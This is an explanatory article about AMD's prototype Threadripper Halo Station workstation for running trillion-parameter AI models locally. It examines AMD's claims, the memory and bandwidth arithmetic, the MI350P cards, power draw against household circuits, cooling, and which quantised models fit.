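# AMD's Threadripper Halo Station and its challenge to Nvidia in local AI computing

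## What AMD announced in Berlin

The Threadripper Halo Station is a prototype workstation from AMD, the American company that competes with Intel in processors and with Nvidia in accelerators, the chips and cards that do the arithmetic of AI models. It is meant to run very large AI models, with around a trillion parameters, beside a desk instead of in a data centre. AMD expects to start selling it in 2027. Nvidia already sells a computer of this kind, the DGX Station, and AMD compares the two on its product page.

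Jack Huynh, the senior vice president who runs AMD's Computing and Graphics Group, presented the Threadripper Halo Station in Berlin on 4 September 2026, during the opening keynote of the consumer-electronics fair IFA. The keynote's theme was "personal AI", and the workstation took up less than three minutes of it, from 35:41 to 38:20 in AMD's replay, according to StorageReview's *AMD Reveals Threadripper Halo Station*. IFA Berlin's summary of the talk, *IFA Opening Keynote 2026 by AMD* (2026), omits the machine and focuses on cancer research, energy and office work.

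On stage, AMD showed a liquid-cooled tower with a glass side panel. It contained a 96-core Threadripper PRO processor and two Instinct MI350P accelerators, cards that AMD had introduced for companies running AI models on their own servers. Each card has 144 GB of fast memory, for a total of 288 GB. The design comes "with a path to four" cards, according to a description quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AMD unveils Threadripper Halo Station, an AI workstation packing 96 cores*, which would bring the total to 576 GB.

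Huynh called the Halo Station "the most powerful workstation in the world", said it could run models with more than a trillion parameters, and finished by calling it "about as close as you can get to a personal supercomputer". The last phrase is a slogan that can't be tested. The first is a performance claim, but AMD published no measurement of the machine with it. The closest support is in two footnotes on the product page from AMD (2026), neither of which involves running an AI model on a Halo Station. In one, AMD compares the Threadripper processor with an Intel Xeon at rendering, engineering and software-compiling work (the AMD test machine had an Nvidia graphics card). In the other, AMD compares the memory of the Halo Station and the DGX Station using published specifications.

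Reports differ on Huynh's trillion-parameter claim. TechFinitive's *AMD announces we're "entering the era of personal AI" at IFA 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying "nearly a trillion", while StorageReview has "more than a trillion". Whether the machine can hold such a model in accelerator memory depends more on the number of cards than on this difference. StorageReview calculates that a trillion parameters in a compact 4-bit format take up roughly 500 GB. That is too much for the 288 GB of accelerator memory in the two-card prototype Huynh was standing next to, but it fits in the 576 GB of the four-card version.

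AMD also advertises up to 2.6 TB of combined memory and 16.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. According to its footnote, both figures are for a system with four accelerators and 2 TB of ordinary system memory. *This is about as close as you can get* (Kelly, 2026) repeats AMD's claim of 3.4 times the total memory of a DGX Station, which is based on the same configuration. The two cards in Berlin have a combined peak bandwidth of 8 TB/s.

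### A prototype, and what AMD left open

Some of the coverage made the event sound like a product launch. Benton, in *AMD unveils 'personal super computer' for new era of computing*, wrote that AMD had "launched" the computer and would release it early next year. AMD calls it "a prototype system" and gives the date only as "Coming in 2027", which could mean any time that year. Benton also wrote that Huynh demonstrated the machine's potential by generating a 3D world and a flight simulator from a single prompt. StorageReview describes no such demonstration in the workstation's segment, and says AMD had yet to show "a token of benchmark data". Even if the demonstration ran on the Halo Station, buyers could learn little from it without knowing which model was used or how long it took.

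The hardware also looked like an early version. StorageReview noticed an ordinary enthusiast's case, a standard PC power supply and custom cooling loops on each card. Olšan's *AMD uvádí vlastní počítač*, an article for the Czech site Cnews, describes the machine as something like a reference design for other manufacturers to build from, and Tom's Hardware also expects AMD's partners to build and ship it. That is a reasonable guess, but AMD has named no partner and has not said whether it will sell the machine itself. It could, since it began selling a small computer of its own, the Ryzen AI Halo, in the summer of 2026. Olšan remarks that in doing so AMD broke something of a taboo by competing with its own customers.

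(The names invite confusion. AMD describes the Ryzen AI Halo as a compact platform for AI developers. It has no Instinct cards, it started out with 128 GB of memory, and its rival is Nvidia's little DGX Spark.)

AMD has not announced a price, and reporters' guesses range from about $50,000 to several hundred thousand dollars. AMD also did not detail storage, networking or chassis options, according to TechSpot's *AMD's new workstation pairs a 96-core Threadripper with 576GB of GPU memory*. StorageReview found little information about how the accelerators connect to each other or how much power the whole machine needs, and Olšan could not tell how AMD would cool four cards in a case that already has radiators on its side and front. AMD has not said what software will come with the machine either, which is a large gap because its appeal depends on running other people's models well.

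Three months later, AMD had filled none of these gaps in public. On 5 December 2026, its IFA page still advertised "Your Personal Supercomputer" without a price or a more exact date. On the same page, AMD promised a "new class of AI workstation experiences" from HP and AMD but did not link HP to the Halo Station. AMD's *PCs & Workstations* newsroom list had no entry for the machine that day either. This is weak evidence that AMD had announced nothing, because the list also omitted its October update to the small Ryzen AI Halo, which brought a new processor and up to 192 GB of memory, at prices from $7,299 (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Now Packs Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495*).

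### AMD's case for the machine

AMD's argument for the Halo Station begins with agents, AI programs that work through a task in many steps, using tools and checking results along the way. An agent can run all day, and every step uses tokens, the fragments of text by which cloud providers bill. In GamesBeat's *AMD launches new Ryzen processors and Ryzen AI Halo dev platform*, Shrout, an analyst at the research firm Signal65, says agents use roughly four to fifteen times as many tokens as chatbots, which answer one question at a time. AMD says Halo Station owners can let agents run for as long as needed without paying for cloud inference.

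Huynh gave a figure for this in the keynote, though for a much smaller machine. He said ten million output tokens from Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's cloud model, cost 90 euros, compared with zero on a PC with AMD's Ryzen AI Max chip. The zero excludes the PC and the electricity, and the comparison ignores any difference in quality between Claude and the model on the PC. If the 90-euro figure is right, multiplying it by Shrout's four to fifteen gives a bill of 360 to 1,350 euros. A buyer would have to avoid many such bills to pay for a workstation in the price range that reporters expect.

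The privacy argument does not depend on volume. AMD's intended buyers include organisations that must keep sensitive data and intellectual property on their own premises, some of which may rule out a cloud service at any price. The other intended buyers are individuals and small teams who feel constrained by cloud access or shared machines: AI researchers, model developers, engineers who run simulations, and creators who work with large generative models. AMD wants them to train and fine-tune models on the machine as well as run them.

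In the keynote, Huynh supported the claim that AI is moving onto personal computers with a comparison that also raises doubts about demand for the Halo Station. GPT-OSS, a 120-billion-parameter model from August 2025, scored 80.1 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. A few months later Qwen 3.5, with only 9 billion parameters, scored 81.7. If small models improve that quickly, fewer people need a machine with 576 GB of accelerator memory. In July AMD had itself argued that local computers would free the cloud "to focus on the largest frontier workloads", but the Halo Station is for people who want to run those workloads at their desks too. Such people surely exist, since one test score doesn't capture everything a large model can do, but AMD has not estimated how many there are.

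### What happens when a model runs on a local machine

Suppose an engineer wants to question an AI model about a confidential sixty-page test report, and her firm owns a four-card Halo Station. She first has to download a model, which is mostly an enormous list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer set by training. She can only do this with an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download. Claude Sonnet 5 is not open-weight, so she cannot run it on her own hardware, however powerful. The machine can therefore be only as useful to her as the best open-weight models are.

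The size of the download depends on how many bits are used for each weight. Developers often use 16, and at that precision a model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 GB. Quantization means storing the weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model needs 500 GB. The software rounds each weight to one of sixteen levels, the most that 4 bits can represent, and keeps a shared scale factor for each small block of weights to preserve their overall size. These scale factors bring real files somewhat above 500 GB. The two common 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, differ mainly in how they handle the blocks. Rounding loses information, and how much the answers suffer depends on the model and on how carefully the rounding is done.

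The machine has two kinds of memory that can hold the weights. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, sits in stacks right beside the accelerator chip and is fast, scarce and expensive. The main processor uses ordinary DDR5 memory, and the machine can have far more of it. Bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its memory, is up to 4 TB/s for the HBM on each MI350P card and about 0.41 TB/s for all the DDR5 together, by Olšan's figures. Digital Citizen's *AMD Threadripper Halo Station Targets Trillion Parameter AI Models* stresses that the two remain separate pools, so software has to manage what goes where. Because HBM is faster, the engineer wants all her weights there if they fit.

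She attaches the report and types her question. Running a finished model like this is called inference, as opposed to training. The software splits her text into tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so sixty pages of 500 words each come to about 40,000 tokens.

The first phase is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt. The accelerators can handle thousands of tokens side by side, and every weight they fetch from memory gets used for all of those tokens, so the limit is usually how fast the chips can calculate. The engineer sees nothing on her screen yet. For each token, each layer of the model computes two sets of numbers, its keys and values, which later tokens will need to refer back to. The software saves them in the KV cache so that it never has to compute them again. For a common type of model the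 size of this cache is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens.

A large model could plausibly have 60 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. Its cache would then take up about a quarter of a megabyte per token, or close to 10 GB for the engineer's report. Some models compress the cache severalfold, but in every version of this design it grows with the length of the text.

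The model then writes the answer, a stage called decode. It produces one token, adds it to the text, and goes through its layers again for the next one. Each pass has to read the weights from memory again to produce just one token, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The minimum time per token is the number of bytes the model reads divided by the memory bandwidth, which is why people who run models locally care so much about bandwidth.

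Mixture-of-experts models reduce the memory bandwidth needed per token, but not the total memory needed. These models divide much of the network into smaller networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. The model reads only the parameters it uses for that token, called the active parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters and 50 billion active ones reads about 25 GB per token, compared with 500 GB if it used all of them. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. This makes the design a good match for a machine with a lot of memory.

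A demonstration at IFA shows how much difference this makes. According to Digital Citizen, AMD ran GLM 5.3 Flash, a model with 320 billion parameters, at 58 tokens per second on a small Ryzen AI Max+ 495 computer with 192 GB of memory. A 1,000-token answer would take about 17 seconds. To fit in memory, the weights must have taken less than 5 bits each, and at 4 bits they would total 160 GB. The memory that Lilly and Olšan describe for AMD's computers of this type has a 256-bit connection and runs at 8,533 million transfers per second, which gives 273 GB/s. Reading 160 GB at that rate takes more than half a second, so a model that used all its weights for each token would produce fewer than two tokens per second. AMD could have reached 58 only if the model reads a small fraction of its weights for each token, perhaps with help from software that drafts several tokens at a time, or if AMD added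 together the output of several conversations.

When AMD advertises "hundreds of agents" on the Halo Station, it also means conversations running at the same time. The agents can share one copy of the weights, and the accelerators can advance many of them in a single pass, which is far more efficient than serving them in turn. But each agent needs its own KV cache. After loading 500 GB of weights, the four-card version has at most 76 GB of HBM left, enough for seven caches the size of the engineer's. Hundreds of agents would need a smaller model, much shorter texts, a more compact cache, or room in the slower memory.

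## The processor, the accelerator cards, power and cooling

The Halo Station's main processor, the Ryzen Threadripper PRO 9995WX, uses the machine's slower memory. The chip has 96 cores and can run 192 threads, or streams of instructions, at once. Tom's Hardware lists a top speed of 5.4 GHz and a power rating of 350 W, and describes the whole machine as more or less a server tray rearranged into a tower.

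The processor is a variation of "Turin", a chip in AMD's EPYC server line, with eight memory channels instead of twelve, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Announces Ryzen Threadripper PRO 9000 "Shimada Peak" HEDT Processors* (2025). It also lacks CXL, a standard for adding memory through the PCIe slots, so an owner can't use CXL to exceed the 2 TB of DDR5 that the platform supports.

Each of the eight channels moves 8 bytes per transfer, and AMD gives the top speed as 6,400 million transfers per second. The peak bandwidth of the system memory is therefore

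8 channels × 6,400 million transfers × 8 bytes = 409.6 GB/s.

A buyer gets the full memory bandwidth only by filling all eight channels. The motherboard that AMD appears to have used in Berlin takes one module per channel, according to Newegg's listing, *ASUS Pro WS WRX90E-SAGE SE EEB Workstation motherboard*. Reaching 2 TB would therefore take eight 256 GB modules. A buyer who started with four of them to save money would have half the memory and half the bandwidth.

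The processor's most useful feature for a machine like this may be its 128 PCIe 5.0 lanes, the data connections that lead to the slots. Each accelerator card uses 16 lanes. An ordinary desktop processor has about two dozen, enough for one card at full width. The Threadripper can run four cards at full width and still have 64 lanes left for drives and networking.

### What the processor does while a model runs

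The accelerators do nearly all of the arithmetic when a model fits in their memory. The processor copies the weights from the drive to the cards, splits the user's text into tokens, groups requests for the cards to process together, starts each calculation on the cards, and turns the resulting tokens back into text. One person chatting with a model would leave most of the processor's 96 cores idle.

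A fast PCIe 5.0 drive reads about 14 GB/s, so loading 500 GB of weights would take about 36 seconds. If the software kept a copy in system memory, it could reload the weights over four PCIe links in about two seconds. With 2 TB of DDR5, an owner could keep several large models in memory and switch between them, which is a good use for memory that is too slow to run them well.

Agents give the processor more to do. An agent that writes software also has to compile it, run tests and search through files, and these jobs run on ordinary processor cores. A hundred agents working at once could make good use of 96 cores, as could engineers running simulations alongside a model.

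The processor can also do some of the model's arithmetic, which matters when the weights don't all fit in HBM. If some of a mixture-of-experts model's experts are in system memory, it is often better for the processor to do their calculations and send the cards only the results, which are small. The processor can read those experts' weights in place at up to 409.6 GB/s. Sending the weights to a card whenever a token needs them would be slower, because one PCIe link carries only about 64 GB/s in that direction, and four links together carry 256 GB/s.

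### Half a data-centre chip on a card

AMD introduced the Instinct MI350P in the spring of 2026 for ordinary air-cooled servers. It was AMD's first standard PCIe card with a current Instinct chip since the MI210 in 2022. In between, AMD sold Instinct accelerators as modules for purpose-built systems, which few offices could house. ServeTheHome's *AMD Intros Instinct MI350P Accelerator* mentions an 11 kW system of this kind.

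The MI350P card uses a smaller chip that AMD makes from the same building blocks as the larger MI350X module. ServeTheHome's writer had first assumed that the card would be a way to use up defective MI350X chips. An MI350X has two I/O dies, which handle memory and outside connections, with four compute dies stacked on each. The MI350P has one I/O die and four compute dies. Both have a top clock speed of 2.2 GHz, but the MI350P has half as much of almost everything else, including 128 compute units instead of 256 and 144 GB of memory instead of 288 GB.

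The memory consists of four 36 GB stacks of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM. The stacks have a combined 4,096 data lines, each carrying 8 billion bits per second. Dividing the total by 8 to convert bits to bytes gives 4,096 GB/s, which AMD's specifications list as 4 TB/s. The four compute dies also share a 128 MB on-chip cache, which avoids some reads from the HBM but is much smaller than the weights of a large model.

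TechSpot reports AMD's claim that the MI350P card has 14 times the bandwidth of any variant of LPDDR5X, the low-power memory in laptops and small AI computers. This is roughly right for small machines such as AMD's own, but not for Nvidia's DGX Station. AMD's footnote about that machine lists 396 GB/s for the LPDDR5X attached to Nvidia's processor, and the MI350P has only about ten times that.

Owners can also divide each card into four parts, each with one compute die and 36 GB of memory. A four-card machine could then run 16 small models at once, each on its own compute die. However, AMD's May 2026 brochure listed support for SR-IOV, which lets separate virtual machines share a card, as a future feature. Teams that want strict separation between users should check whether it is available yet.

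These details describe the MI350P as AMD sells it today. The final Halo Station might use different cards, because it is not due until 2027 and AMD's page for it also uses the looser phrase "Instinct-class accelerators". AMD has given no other sign of a change, and every figure it has published for the machine is based on the MI350P.

### Peak and delivered performance

AMD published both theoretical peak performance figures for the MI350P and "delivered" figures, which are meant to be closer to what a customer will get. StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI350P* gives both in TFLOPS, or trillions of arithmetic operations per second. The percentages below are calculated from those figures.

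| | Peak | Delivered | Delivered as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 (4-bit) | 4,600 TFLOPS | 2,299 TFLOPS | 50% |
| MXFP6 (6-bit) | 4,600 TFLOPS | 1,804 TFLOPS | 39% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 2,300 TFLOPS | 1,529 TFLOPS | 66% |
| MXFP8 (8-bit) | 2,300 TFLOPS | 1,327 TFLOPS | 58% |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 1,150 TFLOPS | 713 TFLOPS | 62% |
| FP16 (16-bit) | 1,150 TFLOPS | 672 TFLOPS | 58% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 90% |

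The card has 512 matrix cores, the circuits that do the multiplying and adding in AI models. AMD's figures imply that each core can perform 4,096 operations per clock cycle on 4-bit numbers, and the clock runs at up to 2.2 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these figures gives a peak of about 4,600 trillion operations per second. The card would reach that peak only if every matrix core were busy in every cycle and the clock stayed at its maximum.

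Real workloads run below the card's peak rate, partly because the chip would exceed 600 W with all its matrix cores busy at full speed, so it has to slow down. Memory bandwidth can also limit performance. At the peak 4-bit rate, the card performs 1,150 operations for each byte it can read from HBM. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and is used in only two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The card therefore needs to process nearly 300 tokens in the same pass before computation becomes the bottleneck. A long prompt easily provides that many, but generating an answer for one user does not, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

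StorageReview attributes the gap to these electrical and memory limits. ServeTheHome gives a similar explanation but notes that AMD has not said how it got the delivered figures. The 6-bit row fits the idea that moving data is part of the problem. AMD's matrix cores process 6-bit and 4-bit numbers at the same peak rate, but 6-bit numbers take up 50% more space, and their delivered rate is about a fifth lower.

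The power ratings don't really support the idea that the MI350P card supplies too little power for its chip. The MI350P gets 600 W, while the MI350X gets 1,000 W for twice the silicon, or 500 W for each half. AMD published no delivered figures when it launched the MI350X, but they might well have shown a similar gap.

In the delivered column, 4-bit arithmetic is only 1.5 times as fast as FP8, compared with twice as fast at peak, though 4-bit weights still take up half the space of FP8 weights. Delivered bandwidth is much closer to its peak, which helps decode. At the delivered rate, four cards would supply 14.4 TB/s instead of the 16 TB/s that AMD counts in its advertised total.

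Sources disagree about whether the delivered figures were measured. ServeTheHome thinks they "seem to be real-world numbers", but Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350P PCIe AI accelerator card with 144GB of HBM3E* calls the 4-bit one an estimate. AMD's brochure gives only the peak figures and labels even those "estimated". StorageReview had not yet tested a card when it printed the table. The delivered figures are best read as a more modest claim by AMD for the air-cooled server card. Liquid cooling could help the Halo Station's cards a little, since cooler chips waste less power, but the 600 W limit would presumably stay.

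(A warning for anyone comparing specifications: the Tom's Hardware article lists 2.3 PFLOPS for FP16 and 4.6 PFLOPS for FP8, where one PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS. Both are double the peaks in the table. They match the figures AMD gives "with sparsity", a mode in which the hardware skips weights that a developer has set to zero in a regular pattern. A model without that pattern gets no benefit from it.)

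### No direct link between the cards

The largest sacrifice in the MI350P is direct communication between cards. An MI350X has seven of AMD's Infinity Fabric links, which connect it directly to the other accelerators in its server. AMD doesn't make these links available on the MI350P, so data going from one card to another has to travel through the PCIe slot, which also carries the card's traffic to the processor. Nvidia offers a way to connect four of its H200 NVL cards directly.

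AMD rates this connection at 128 GB/s counting both directions, or about 64 GB/s each way. A card can read its own HBM roughly 60 times faster than it can receive data from another card. The 576 GB quoted for four cards is therefore four separate pools of 144 GB with much slower connections between them.

ServeTheHome considers this arguably the card's biggest drawback compared with the MI350X, because it limits the use of models that don't fit on one card. It thinks a server with eight MI350Ps is better suited to running eight models than to running one large model across all eight cards. StorageReview, however, considers PCIe workable for inference, even when the model is divided among the cards. It recommends the larger modules for training in which the accelerators must constantly combine their results.

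The two outlets were writing about servers, but their disagreement also applies to the Halo Station. The trillion-parameter models in AMD's pitch need all four cards, an arrangement that ServeTheHome thinks the MI350P handles less well. Four cards need less coordination than eight, and how much the narrow connections slow them down depends heavily on how the software divides the model. Still, it is odd for AMD to base its pitch on the one job for which these cards lack the usual equipment.

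AMD's other promise, running hundreds of agents, fits the hardware better. An owner could load a copy of a medium-sized model onto each card and send a quarter of the agents to each copy. The missing links between the cards wouldn't matter then, because the cards would exchange almost no data.

The lack of direct links between the cards would matter most in training. Usually, each card works through different examples and then shares its corrections to the weights, so that all the cards end up with the same model. For a model with 10 billion parameters, corrections stored in 16 bits take up 20 GB. With the standard way of combining them on four cards, each card has to send about 30 GB per training step, which takes nearly half a second over PCIe even under ideal conditions. Software can hide part of that delay by running other calculations during the transfer. Many people who fine-tune models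 also train only a small set of added weights, which leaves very little to send. It is therefore quite plausible that owners can fine-tune models on the machine, as AMD claims, but less plausible that they could train a large model on it from scratch.

### Power from the wall

In its report on the Berlin event, StorageReview added up the ratings of two cards and the processor:

2 × 600 W + 350 W = 1,550 W.

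Four cards and the processor come to 2,750 W. AMD also provides a 450 W setting on the MI350P for servers with less power or cooling, and using it on all four cards would bring that total down to 2,150 W. AMD has not published how much the lower setting reduces performance. Decode might slow down less than prefill, but that is a guess.

These totals leave out the memory, drives, fans, pumps and network card, and the power supply wastes some electricity as heat. If the other parts need 150 W and the power supply is 92% efficient, as good ones typically are, the four-card machine would draw about 3,150 W from the wall. Notebookcheck's *AMD unveils 96-core AI monster with enough memory for trillion-parameter models* (2026) and ServerNews' *AMD анонсировала рабочую станцию Threadripper Halo Station с Instinct MI350P для ИИ-задач* (2026) both give figures above 3 kW. Those figures are also sums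 of component ratings, so they don't confirm how much power the machine actually draws.

Whether a wall socket can supply this depends on the country. A common American circuit provides 120 volts and 15 amps, or 1,800 W. To keep wires and breakers from overheating, the US electrical code limits a load that lasts three hours or more to 80% of that, or 1,440 W. The same limit on a 20-amp circuit is 1,920 W. A typical circuit in continental Europe provides 230 volts and 16 amps, or 3,680 W. European countries have their own rules, but the same 20% margin, which leaves 2,944 W, would be sensible for a machine that runs for days through a household plug.

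| Configuration | Processor and cards | Estimated draw from the wall | 120 V, 15 A (1,440 W continuous) | 120 V, 20 A (1,920 W continuous) | 230 V, 16 A (2,944 W with the same margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cards at 450 W | 1,250 W | 1,520 W | Slightly too much | Fits | Fits |
| Two cards at 600 W | 1,550 W | 1,850 W | Too much | Barely fits | Fits |
| Four cards at 450 W | 2,150 W | 2,500 W | Too much | Too much | Fits |
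| Four cards at 600 W | 2,750 W | 3,150 W | Too much | Too much | Within the 3,680 W maximum, but not the margin |

The continuous limit applies here because AMD expects agents to run on the machine all day. By this estimate, even the two-card prototype would need a 20-amp circuit in the United States, and no other large load could share it. An ordinary socket in Berlin could power it comfortably.

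The four-card version is harder to place because no standard 120-volt circuit of 20 amps or less could run it at full load, even at the 450 W setting. A 20-amp circuit at 240 volts could carry 3,840 W continuously. Many American homes have a 240-volt circuit for a clothes dryer, but an office would probably need an electrician to install one. In Britain, the plug's 13-amp fuse limits power to just under 3,000 W at 230 volts.

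In everyday use the machine should draw less power than its ratings suggest, because the processor is seldom fully busy during inference and the accelerators spend much of decode waiting for data. A manufacturer could also set a lower power limit to suit local sockets. But running hundreds of agents at once would push the cards towards full load, so buyers who plan to do this would need to allow for the full rated power.

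### Cooling a server card under a desk

The standard MI350P has no fan. It has one long heatsink, and the server's fans force air through it from end to end. StorageReview names two servers built for eight such cards, the Dell PowerEdge XE7740 and the HPE ProLiant DL380a Gen12. Such fans are loud, but noise hardly matters in a server room.

A desktop tower has no such forced airflow, so AMD needed another way to cool the cards, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Announces Threadripper Halo Station*. The cards in Berlin were the first liquid-cooled MI350Ps the site had seen, as AMD did not offer that version at launch. In a liquid-cooled card, a pump pushes coolant over the chip and then through a radiator, where fans blow the heat into the air.

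According to TechSpot, AMD said that the processor and each card have their own liquid cooling. ServeTheHome describes these as closed loops, sealed units like those sold to PC enthusiasts, whereas StorageReview reported custom loops. Separate loops are easy to assemble, and a failed pump affects only one chip, but they can't share spare capacity. In a shared loop, the processor's radiator could help cool the cards whenever the processor was idle, as it often is while a model runs. ServeTheHome takes the separate loops as a sign that AMD built the show unit from off-the-shelf parts and had not yet optimised the design.

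Huynh said that AMD chose liquid cooling "because we want all that power to stay super quiet". AMD has published no noise measurements, and noise is hard to judge from a keynote, but the airflow the machine needs can be estimated. Warming a cubic metre of air by one degree Celsius takes about 1,200 joules. If the air leaves the case 15 degrees warmer than it entered, the two-card machine needs about 85 litres of air per second to remove 1,550 W, and the four-card version needs about 150 to remove 2,750 W. A good 120 mm fan moves perhaps 25 litres per second in the open and less through a radiator. The two-card machine could manage with a handful of fans at moderate speed. The four-card version would need more than six, and preferably many more so that each can turn slowly.

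Even with liquid cooling, practically all the electricity the machine uses ends up as heat in the room. At 3,150 W, that is like running two portable heaters at full power, and removing the heat would take an air conditioner rated at nearly 11,000 BTU per hour. Notebookcheck concludes that the machine is better suited to a server room than to a home office. That seems right for the four-card version at full load, even though AMD presents the product as AI computing without a server room. The two-card version is closer to what AMD promises, at least in a room with decent ventilation.

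### Room for four cards

AMD has shown only two cards in a working layout, and ServeTheHome couldn't tell whether the promised "path" to four means that AMD will sell a four-card version or that customers could add cards themselves. Adding them would be more complicated than a normal upgrade because the customer would need liquid-cooled MI350Ps, two more radiators and a much larger power supply.

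The motherboard should have room for four MI350P cards. ServeTheHome reported that the show unit appeared to use an ASUS Pro WS WRX90E-SAGE SE, which anyone can buy. It has seven long PCIe 5.0 slots. The standard MI350P is two slots wide, so four cards could go into the first, third, fifth and seventh. The last card would extend past the end of the row, so the case would need an eighth opening at the back. The cards are 10.5 inches (about 27 cm) long, which is shorter than many gaming cards.

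Four double-width cards would leave no slot free for anything else, including the network card in the Berlin prototype. Network cards of that type usually provide faster connections than the 10-gigabit port on AMD's small Ryzen AI Halo. Without one, the owner would have only the two 10-gigabit ports on the motherboard. AMD could avoid the problem by making the liquid-cooled cards thinner, since they don't need the large heatsink, but it has not published their dimensions.

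The radiators look harder to fit than the cards. They already took up the side and front of the Berlin tower, and a four-card machine would need five cooling loops if AMD kept a separate one for each chip. But neither ServeTheHome nor StorageReview, which both looked closely at the show unit, reports that it lacked space for two more cards. The board also limits the choice of case because it uses a large format called SSI EEB. According to *Asus Pro WS WRX90E-SAGE SE*, a page from the American workstation builder Puget Systems, only certain full-size towers and rack cases can hold it.

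The prototype used a standard PC (ATX) power supply of unknown wattage. Gigabyte uses a 1,600 W supply in a Threadripper machine it sells for AI work, according to TweakTown's *GIGABYTE's new AI TOP 500 TRX50 desktop PC*. With two MI350Ps and the 9995WX at full load, a supply of that size would have only 50 W left for everything else. With four cards, the machine would need about 2,900 W. A few ATX supplies come close to that or exceed it, but they need more than 200 volts to do so.

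The other option is two power supplies, which the motherboard supports, according to ASUS's *Pro WS WRX90E-SAGE SE*. This could also get around the limits of American sockets. If each supply had its own 20-amp circuit and carried half the load, together they could provide 3,840 W continuously, enough for four cards at full power. At the 450 W setting, two 15-amp circuits would be enough. The owner would have to check that the two sockets are on different circuits, which in many offices means tracing them back to the breaker panel.

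## Which AI models fit in its memory

Anyone can check AMD's promise of trillion-parameter models with one formula:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

A trillion parameters at exactly 4 bits each take up 500 GB, as StorageReview calculated. Real files are larger because they also contain scale factors, whose size depends on the format.

MXFP4 stores 4-bit weights in blocks of 32, with one 8-bit scale per block. Each block takes 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per weight. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16 with an 8-bit scale each, or 4.5 bits per weight.

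| Format | Bits per weight | Size of a trillion weights | Left over in 576 GB | Most weights that fit in 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 2,000 GB | Doesn't fit | 144 billion |
| 8-bit | 8 | 1,000 GB | Doesn't fit | 288 billion |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 563 GB | 13 GB | 512 billion |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 531 GB | 45 GB | 542 billion |
| 4-bit without scales | 4 | 500 GB | 76 GB | 576 billion |

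The four-card version can barely hold a trillion parameters in MXFP4, which leaves about 11 GB per card for the KV cache and the software's working space. The two-card prototype has room for only about 540 billion MXFP4 parameters, even with no cache, and a trillion would fit only at 2.3 bits each.

MXFP4 is the most important format for this machine. AMD's *Hands-on Quantizing and Serving of Large Models* lists the MI350 and MI355X as accelerators that run it natively, and the MI350P belongs to the same family. AMD also has software that converts NVFP4 models to MXFP4. Zeng (2026), in *Posts by Kelin Zeng*, presents this conversion as an efficient way to run those models on the larger Instinct modules.

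The advertised 576 GB is a fair working limit, though it probably understates the installed memory slightly. Memory chips come in binary sizes, in which a gigabyte is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than the billion bytes used for file sizes. vLLM is a widely used program for running models, and its guide *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* gives the MI355X's capacity in these larger units. By the same count, four MI350Ps should hold about 618 billion bytes. But AMD's launch commands limit vLLM to 90% of each card's memory, which leaves about 557 GB. An owner can raise that percentage, at some risk of crashes when a job needs more memory than expected.

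### A real trillion-parameter model

The Chinese company Moonshot AI makes a series of open-weight models that closely match AMD's description. Its latest trillion-parameter model is Kimi K2.7 Code, a model for programming agents from June 2026. It uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token and has 61 layers with a hidden size of 7,168 (the number of values that represent each token as it passes through the model). According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, the download is 595 GB, which is more than AMD's 576 GB even though Moonshot already stores most of the weights at 4 bits.

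The model's dimensions explain the extra size. Each expert consists of three grids of 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or 44 million in all. Each of 60 layers has 384 experts, so the experts alone have about 1.015 trillion weights. Moonshot stores these as 4-bit whole numbers (INT4) in blocks of 32. The file size implies that each block also has a 16-bit scale, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per weight and the experts' total to 571 GB. Most of the remaining 24 GB or so is attention layers and other parts that every token uses, which Moonshot left at 16 bits.

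The 595 GB model would fit in the 618 billion bytes that the cards should actually hold, but it would leave less than 6 GB free on each card. An owner would do better to convert the experts to MXFP4, which would shrink the model to about 563 GB. Compressing most of the shared parts too would bring it to about 550 GB. AMD offers a ready-made conversion, *Kimi-K2.7-Code-MXFP4*. Its launch command divides the model among four accelerators and limits each conversation to 8,192 tokens, or about a dozen pages. That limit may only be a cautious example setting, but it is about 3% of the 262,144 tokens that the model can handle.

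Kimi's design makes the KV cache for long conversations unusually small. Many models save separate keys and values for several attention heads, the parts of a layer that look back at earlier tokens. Kimi has 64 heads. If each one saved a key and a value of 128 numbers, the standard formula would give 2 MB per token. Instead, Kimi uses multi-head latent attention, in which all the heads share one compressed record. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists its dimensions: 512 numbers for the content and 64 for the token's position. At 2 bytes per number, the cache takes up

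(512 + 64) × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token,

or about 70 kB, which is 28 times less.

| Length of each conversation | One user | Ten users |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 tokens (the engineer's sixty-page report) | 2.8 GB | 28 GB |
| 262,144 tokens (the model's maximum) | 18 GB | 184 GB |

Storing the cache at 8 bits per number would halve these figures, with some loss of precision.

If the weights take up 550 GB, the remaining 26 GB can hold the cache for nine conversations the length of the engineer's report, or for one at the maximum length. The number could be much lower in practice. Software often splits every layer across all the cards so that they can work on the same token at once. With most models, each card then stores the cache for its own heads, but Kimi's heads all use the same record, so each card keeps a full copy. The 6.5 GB free on each card is then enough for only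 two of the shorter conversations. Giving each card its own set of layers avoids the duplication, because each card stores the cache only for those layers, but the cards have to take turns on each token.

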